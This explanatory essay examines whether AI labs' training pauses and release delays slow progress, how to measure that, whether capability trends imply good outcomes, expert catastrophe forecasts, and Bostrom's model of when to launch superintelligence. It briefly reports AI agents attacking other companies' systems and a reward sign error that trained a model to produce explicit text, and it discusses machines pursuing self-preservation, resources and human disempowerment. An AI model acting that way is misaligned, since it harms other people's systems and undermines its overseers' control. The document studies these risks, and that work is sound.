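A company can delay a release without slowing its research. Elon Musk said in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold what they had developed (reported in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding a model keeps criminals from misusing it, but the company's own researchers can use it to build the next one. A long delay can therefore leave the public further behind what companies can do in private.

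Tech Trenches reports that Amodei said Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. That delay was longer than any of the training pauses. Anthropic kept releasing models during the autumn. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November.

Delaying a training run is more likely to slow a company's research, but the company may catch up. Its researchers can use the time to run smaller experiments, which may improve the later run. The delay slows progress only if the models that follow are weaker or later than they would otherwise have been.

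The best score on Epoch's Capabilities Index has been rising by about 15 points a year, which gives a rough idea of how much these delays could matter. The table shows how many points would be lost to each delay if all progress at the frontier had stopped for that time, a far greater interruption than the one that happened.

| Delay | Length | Maximum effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause in some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | 0.6 |
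| OpenAI's September pause in frontier training | 11 days | 0.5 |
| Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run | At least 6 weeks | 1.7 or more |
| Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos | About 4 months | 5 |
| The extra time Amodei wants | 1 to 2 years | 15 to 30 |

Epoch's scores change by a few tenths of a point when it re-estimates them. For example, OpenAI's o1 had 142.3 points in one edition and 142.7 in another. A two-week halt is therefore too short to detect from these scores. The delay to Mythos might have been visible in a record of public releases, but it would have looked like slower progress even if research inside Anthropic had not slowed.

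### How to tell whether a pause worked

There is no sign yet that any of these efforts changed the trend. GPT-6 Astra was slightly above Epoch's trend in September, but this is very weak evidence about the effect of the pauses, because OpenAI had presumably done most of Astra's training before August. The models whose training the pauses interrupted came out later, and Anthropic has not yet started the pretraining run it postponed.

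A score on the old trend would not prove that the pauses failed, either. AI's growing help with research might otherwise have pushed progress above 15 points a year, in which case the pauses may have kept it on trend. To find out, researchers need to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without the pauses.

One way to detect the effect of a slowdown is to publish a forecast before it begins, with margins based on past errors, and compare it with later scores. Suppose such forecasts typically miss by two points and scores normally rise by 15 points a year. A complete halt would have to last about seven weeks to produce a gap as large as a typical miss. Halving the pace for a year would leave scores 7.5 points below the forecast, which would be much easier to see.

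A pause may also slow a company a lot without affecting the best score, because the index follows the best model from any company. If OpenAI stops for three months and Anthropic does not, Anthropic's next model can keep the best score rising on trend. Researchers should therefore track each company separately and compare those that paused with those that did not, before and after the pause. The study of American war production compared factories in a similar way.

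This comparison is harder for AI because only a few companies work at the frontier and they learn from one another. They also choose when to pause. OpenAI paused when its models had become unusually capable of attacking other systems, and a company tends to reach that point when it is making fast progress. A simple comparison could therefore make pausing appear to speed AI up.

OpenAI's plan to publish its perplexity scores will be of limited help in measuring the effect of its pause. Perplexity does not capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, which companies develop largely through reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI paused. Perplexity would be a better test of Anthropic's delay to pretraining, but only if Anthropic published comparable figures for its own models. Pachocki has said that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, but that matters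 little when researchers compare one company's progress before and after a pause.

Embedded evaluators could provide a better record than either company has so far. They could write down when a company plans to start each training run, when the run actually starts and how much computing power it uses, then publish these figures once they are no longer commercially sensitive. The record would have to start before the next pause, because a company can too easily revise its account of what it had planned.

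## Whether a trend can show that the outcome will be good

METR's chart shows the length of the tasks AI can complete, and Farmer and Lafond's records show what products cost. Neither measures how well people's lives go. As the price of making DNA to order falls, it becomes cheaper both to design a vaccine and to build a dangerous virus. A forecaster could predict that price perfectly and still not know whether people will do more of one or the other. To conclude from a trend that the outcome will be good, a forecaster also needs a premise that connects capability with welfare.

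Some trends measure something people value, such as life expectancy. Extending one of these avoids the logical gap, but, as Popper would have said, the forecast then depends on whether the conditions behind the trend will last.

### The record of past progress

The most common premise is that technology has mostly made life better so far, and the evidence for it is strong. About four in ten children born in 1800 died before age five, compared with fewer than one in 25 today. World life expectancy has risen from around 30 years to about 73. Technology was not the only cause, but vaccines, sewers and fertiliser account for much of the improvement.

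The gains did not always reach people quickly. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in 2009 that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years wages grew faster than output. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that people share widely in the gains when new machines create work for them and they have the power to bargain. British workers eventually had both, since factories needed them and they could form unions and, increasingly, vote.

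Full automation would remove the first condition and much of the second, because a strike achieves nothing if nobody needs the strikers' labor. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Transport and farming improved enormously over that period, but most horses were no longer worth the cost of feeding. People are better protected than horses because they own property and can vote. But under full automation their welfare would depend on those protections lasting, which past technological progress does not guarantee.

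People have also been able to correct their mistakes. Leaded petrol went on sale in the 1920s and harmed children's brains for decades before the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021. The correction was slow, as it was with CFCs, but enough people were alive and in charge to make it. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone or permanently took power away from people, nobody could correct it.

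The record of past technologies provides little evidence about the risk of human extinction. If people had developed 100 major technologies, each with a 3 per cent chance of destroying humanity, the chance of surviving them all would have been about 5 per cent. Surviving 100 technologies therefore cannot firmly rule out a risk of almost 3 per cent for the next one. The evidence is even weaker than this calculation suggests, because nobody would be around to study a record that ended in extinction.

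### Whether smarter machines will share human values

In a discussion with More about what will remain human after the Singularity, Kurzweil expects machine intelligence to be "infused with (our better) human values" because it will derive from human designs and from studying the brain. But he adds that this is something "we need to strive for", which makes it a goal and not a consequence of the trend. The word "better" also concedes that human origins don't guarantee good values, since human intelligence has designed prison camps as well as hospitals.

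AI did not come from copying the brain, but a newer version of the premise is that language models learn human values from human writing. They do learn a lot about what people value, but knowing what someone values is different from caring about it. A swindler, for example, can know what his victims value and use that knowledge to cheat them.

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the best-known argument against expecting intelligence to bring good values with it. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) proposes that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A chess program is a small example. One part searches through possible moves and another scores the resulting positions. If a programmer reverses the sign of the scores, the program searches just as skilfully for ways to lose.

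Something like this has happened by accident. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training a language model on people's ratings when a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. The raters had given very low marks to sexually explicit text, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to produce only that kind of text, in fluent English.

Bostrom also claimed that many different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Whatever a machine's goal is, the machine will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on and controlling more resources. A very capable machine might therefore come into conflict with people even if harming them is not one of its goals.

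Some philosophers reply that there are moral truths, and that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover and act on them. Bostrom can accept that such truths exist. Being very good at predicting and planning is enough to make a machine dangerous, and neither skill obviously includes a motive to be good.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) think the word "intelligence" has two senses in the argument. They argue that a machine would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its own goals, to outwit all of humanity. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching goals that are already fixed. This is a real gap in the argument, but it offers little reassurance, because a machine might examine its goals and keep them, just as someone can think carefully about the arguments against eating meat and go on eating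 it.

A stronger criticism is that the thesis concerns what is possible, and most possible machines will never exist. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) argue against inferring that AI will probably have bad goals because there are many more bad goals than good ones. Similar counting would imply that neural networks memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, since far more networks do that than generalise well. In practice, training usually produces networks that generalise. The goals AI develops therefore depend on how people train it, which is a reason to study training but does not show that the result will be good.

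Amodei is also sceptical of such abstract arguments. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström quotes him as saying that people who do not build AI every day underestimate how easily "clean-sounding stories" turn out to be wrong. Häggström replies that if Amodei's experience shows where the argument fails, he should identify the faulty step. That is fair, but the premise that smarter machines will be kinder is also a clean-sounding story. OpenAI's agents had learned from human writing and still attacked other companies' systems in July.

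### People who are no longer needed

Barnett and colleagues expect a good outcome because they think machines that do all the work will produce enormous wealth, as well as cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people. They also suggest that people might be able to eliminate chronic pain and increase their capacity for joy. They conclude that the benefits will probably far exceed the costs and that "we should be glad".

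Keller objects in *Water Above the Ocean* that this part of the essay is a paragraph and a half of possibilities without evidence. The medical part is plausible, since machines that could do all scientific work would very likely find new treatments. But it doesn't cover who would get them, and most of the other benefits are ones people "could" or "might" gain.

Keller's own argument begins with countries whose governments can live off oil or minerals, and so have more reason to control the resource than to treat their citizens well. Economists call this the resource curse. A government whose machines do all the work would be in a similar position, since it would not need its citizens' labour. The citizens' welfare would then depend on the kindness of rulers or on the power of people who produce nothing of economic value, and Keller writes that "neither is a good bet".

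Oil does not ruin every country. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large reserves in 1969, and it saved much of the income for its citizens. Pensioners in many countries also live fairly well without working, although workers have a reason to support them because they expect to grow old themselves. Both examples suggest that people could do well after full automation if strong institutions already existed. People can partly choose whether those institutions come first, and Keller, who thinks the odds of a good future are decent, wants democracies to prepare.

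Institutions could also weaken without anyone attacking them, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes how the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from human control. For example, if a government collects most of its taxes from automated companies, it has less reason to listen to voters, who then find it harder to demand a share of the companies' profits.

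### Competition that nobody guides

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom disputed what he called the Panglossian view, after the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. This view holds that evolution has produced ever more complex and worthwhile forms of life, so biological and technological evolution will probably continue in a good direction. Bostrom replied that competition favours whatever reproduces and gains resources most effectively, which in the past happened to include many things people value but need not always do so.

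In one of his two examples, people have become software and can replace parts of their minds with standard modules that work better. Each replacement makes economic sense, but the modules are not conscious, and eventually nobody in a very productive economy experiences anything. In the other, humour, art and play disappear because they survived largely as ways to show off one's abilities, and a cheap certificate from a testing company does that better.

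A small difference in growth is enough to cause this. Suppose half of all resources belong to people who spend some of their income on music and friendship, so their wealth grows by 9 per cent a year, while their rivals reinvest everything and grow by 10 per cent. The first group's share falls to 1 per cent in about 500 years. Software can grow much faster by copying itself. If the groups grow by 90 and 100 per cent a month, the same decline takes about seven and a half years.

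The example assumes that competition continues and that nobody protects the losers. Laws could change both, by taxing the rivals or by guaranteeing everyone a permanent share of resources. Bostrom argued that under some conditions the only remedy would be worldwide coordination to change which kinds of beings prosper. Such coordination would need a very powerful authority, which could itself be a disaster. His scenarios are speculative, but they show that intelligence and wealth could keep growing along a smooth curve after everything people value had disappeared.

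### Forecasts of catastrophe

Capability curves do not measure whether the outcome will be good, so researchers have asked experts to forecast it. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that experts put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" result for humanity at about one in three. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. About two-thirds thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5 per cent.

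In the survey, different groups of researchers answered questions about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered a similar question before a discussion of the subject, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the survey's mean answer to a version with a time limit.

| Who answered | Cause of the catastrophe | Median | Mean |
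|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Advances in AI | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers | People's inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI researchers | Advances in AI, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Harvard audience | Advances in AI, if "unimpeded" | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. The top two rows are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is one way advances in AI could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than a catastrophe from AI advances overall, yet its median is twice as high. The wording of the question, or chance differences between the groups, can evidently double the median estimate.

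AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Across the first three, researchers' median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome stayed at 5 per cent, although AI improved enormously and they came to expect advanced AI sooner.

Individual estimates are even further apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists figures from below 0.01 per cent, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of the difference comes from what people count as doom. The paper lists 46 per cent for Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment. That was his 2023 estimate of the chance that people would somehow irreversibly ruin their future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most humans would die in that time at 20 per cent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation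 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation, which could also fall well short of extinction.

Definitions cannot explain all of the disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views of the risk. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved much after long discussion. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found would be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap between their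 estimates.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer for a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group a 40 per cent chance, that AI would cause severe harm over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon things could go wrong and how badly, since even the sceptics did not think that progress guaranteed a good outcome.

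*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) extended the survey to language models, putting its main question to 241 of them from 33 developers. The models learned from much of the same human writing, so the 10% figure is far from a consensus of 241 independent opinions.

All these forecasts include a guess about what people will do. Suppose two forecasters agree that the risk is 30 per cent if governments do little and 5 per cent if they act firmly. One thinks firm action has an 80 per cent chance and so puts the total risk at 10 per cent. The other gives it a 20 per cent chance and gets 25 per cent, even though they agree about the technology. Each total also describes the eventual risk poorly, because that risk will be either 30 per cent or 5 per cent. The Harvard question removed part of this uncertainty with the word "unimpeded", which may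 be one reason its answers were so high.

A warning can also prevent the outcome it predicts, if it persuades governments to act. A forecast used to decide whether to steer should give the risk under each policy separately.

### When a delay is worth its cost

Even a reliable estimate of the risk would not settle how fast to go, because delay also does harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to having dangerous surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. He assumes that people now alive would live another 40 years on average without it. If it went well, he assumes medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them another 1,400 years on average.

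Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400) and p the chance that the launch kills everyone. If people wait t years, the average number of years that those now alive can expect is:

E = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p)/m₁

The first term counts the years people live while waiting for the launch, and the second counts the years after it for those who live to see it. Suppose p is 20 per cent now and ten years of safety research would halve it. The table gives the expected years under three assumptions about what is at stake.

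| What counts | Launch now, 20% risk | Wait ten years, 10% risk | Wait ten years, still 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, with 1,400 years after success | 1,120 | 990 | 881 |
| People now alive, with 60 years after success | 48 | 51 | 46 |
| Civilisation, lasting a million years after success | 800,000 | 900,000 | 800,000 |

If success would add 1,400 years to the average life, launching now is better than waiting ten years. About 22 per cent of people now alive would die during the wait, and even research that removed the risk completely would not make up for those deaths. If success would add only 20 years, waiting is slightly better. If the whole future of civilisation counts, a ten-year delay hardly matters, and halving the risk is worth far more than avoiding the delay. In these examples, waiting without any gain in safety is never clearly better, no matter whose lives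 are counted.

Bostrom (2003) had already set out both sides of this choice in *Astronomical Waste*. He argued that someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, because galaxies last for billions of years and one per cent of a billion is ten million. He added that someone who cares only about people who exist, or will exist anyway, should give more weight to speed. His 2026 paper examines the second view and leaves the first for later.

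The paper also compares launching immediately with never launching. Launching raises average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97 per cent. At that risk, a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years, roughly what people would have left without a launch. The limit depends heavily on how much people value the distant future. If they value each year 3 per cent less than the one before, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, his formulas give a limit of 44 per cent. If they value all years equally but success adds only 20 years of life, the limit is 33 per cent.

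When people can choose the date, his model recommends waiting until research has brought the risk down to a certain level:

risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. The formula gives the following results when people value all years equally.

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Launch when risk is | Wait, starting from 20% | Wait, starting from 50% |
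|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

The longest waits are justified when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If progress is very slow, too many people die during the wait for too little extra safety, and if it is very fast, the research is soon finished. Nobody knows the actual rate, and it can't be inferred from trends in AI's capabilities.

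Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because researchers can then test the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly until that point and then pausing for some months or a few years. Amodei gave a similar reason for thinking a pause in 2023 would have been too early. Bostrom also warns that a pause could push the work into secret military programmes, or last so long that people never get the benefits. He does not endorse any particular policy.

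In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says the analysis that includes future generations "might never get done". Häggström finds this hard to excuse in a writer who did so much to make people take those generations seriously. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom does model people who are more cautious than a simple average implies, which lengthens the recommended waits, though not dramatically. But his calculation cannot show whether people agree to the risk, and his paper does not discuss consent. Häggström thinks nobody should launch a superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

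The best date for superintelligence also differs from person to person. According to Bostrom, people who are old, ill or poor should generally want it sooner than those who are young and comfortable, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. The people who decide may have other reasons to hurry, such as profit or fame. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole, but that selfish decision-makers should accept a higher risk. He concluded that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the total risk, since a selfish developer who would otherwise have waited may decide to launch because of them.
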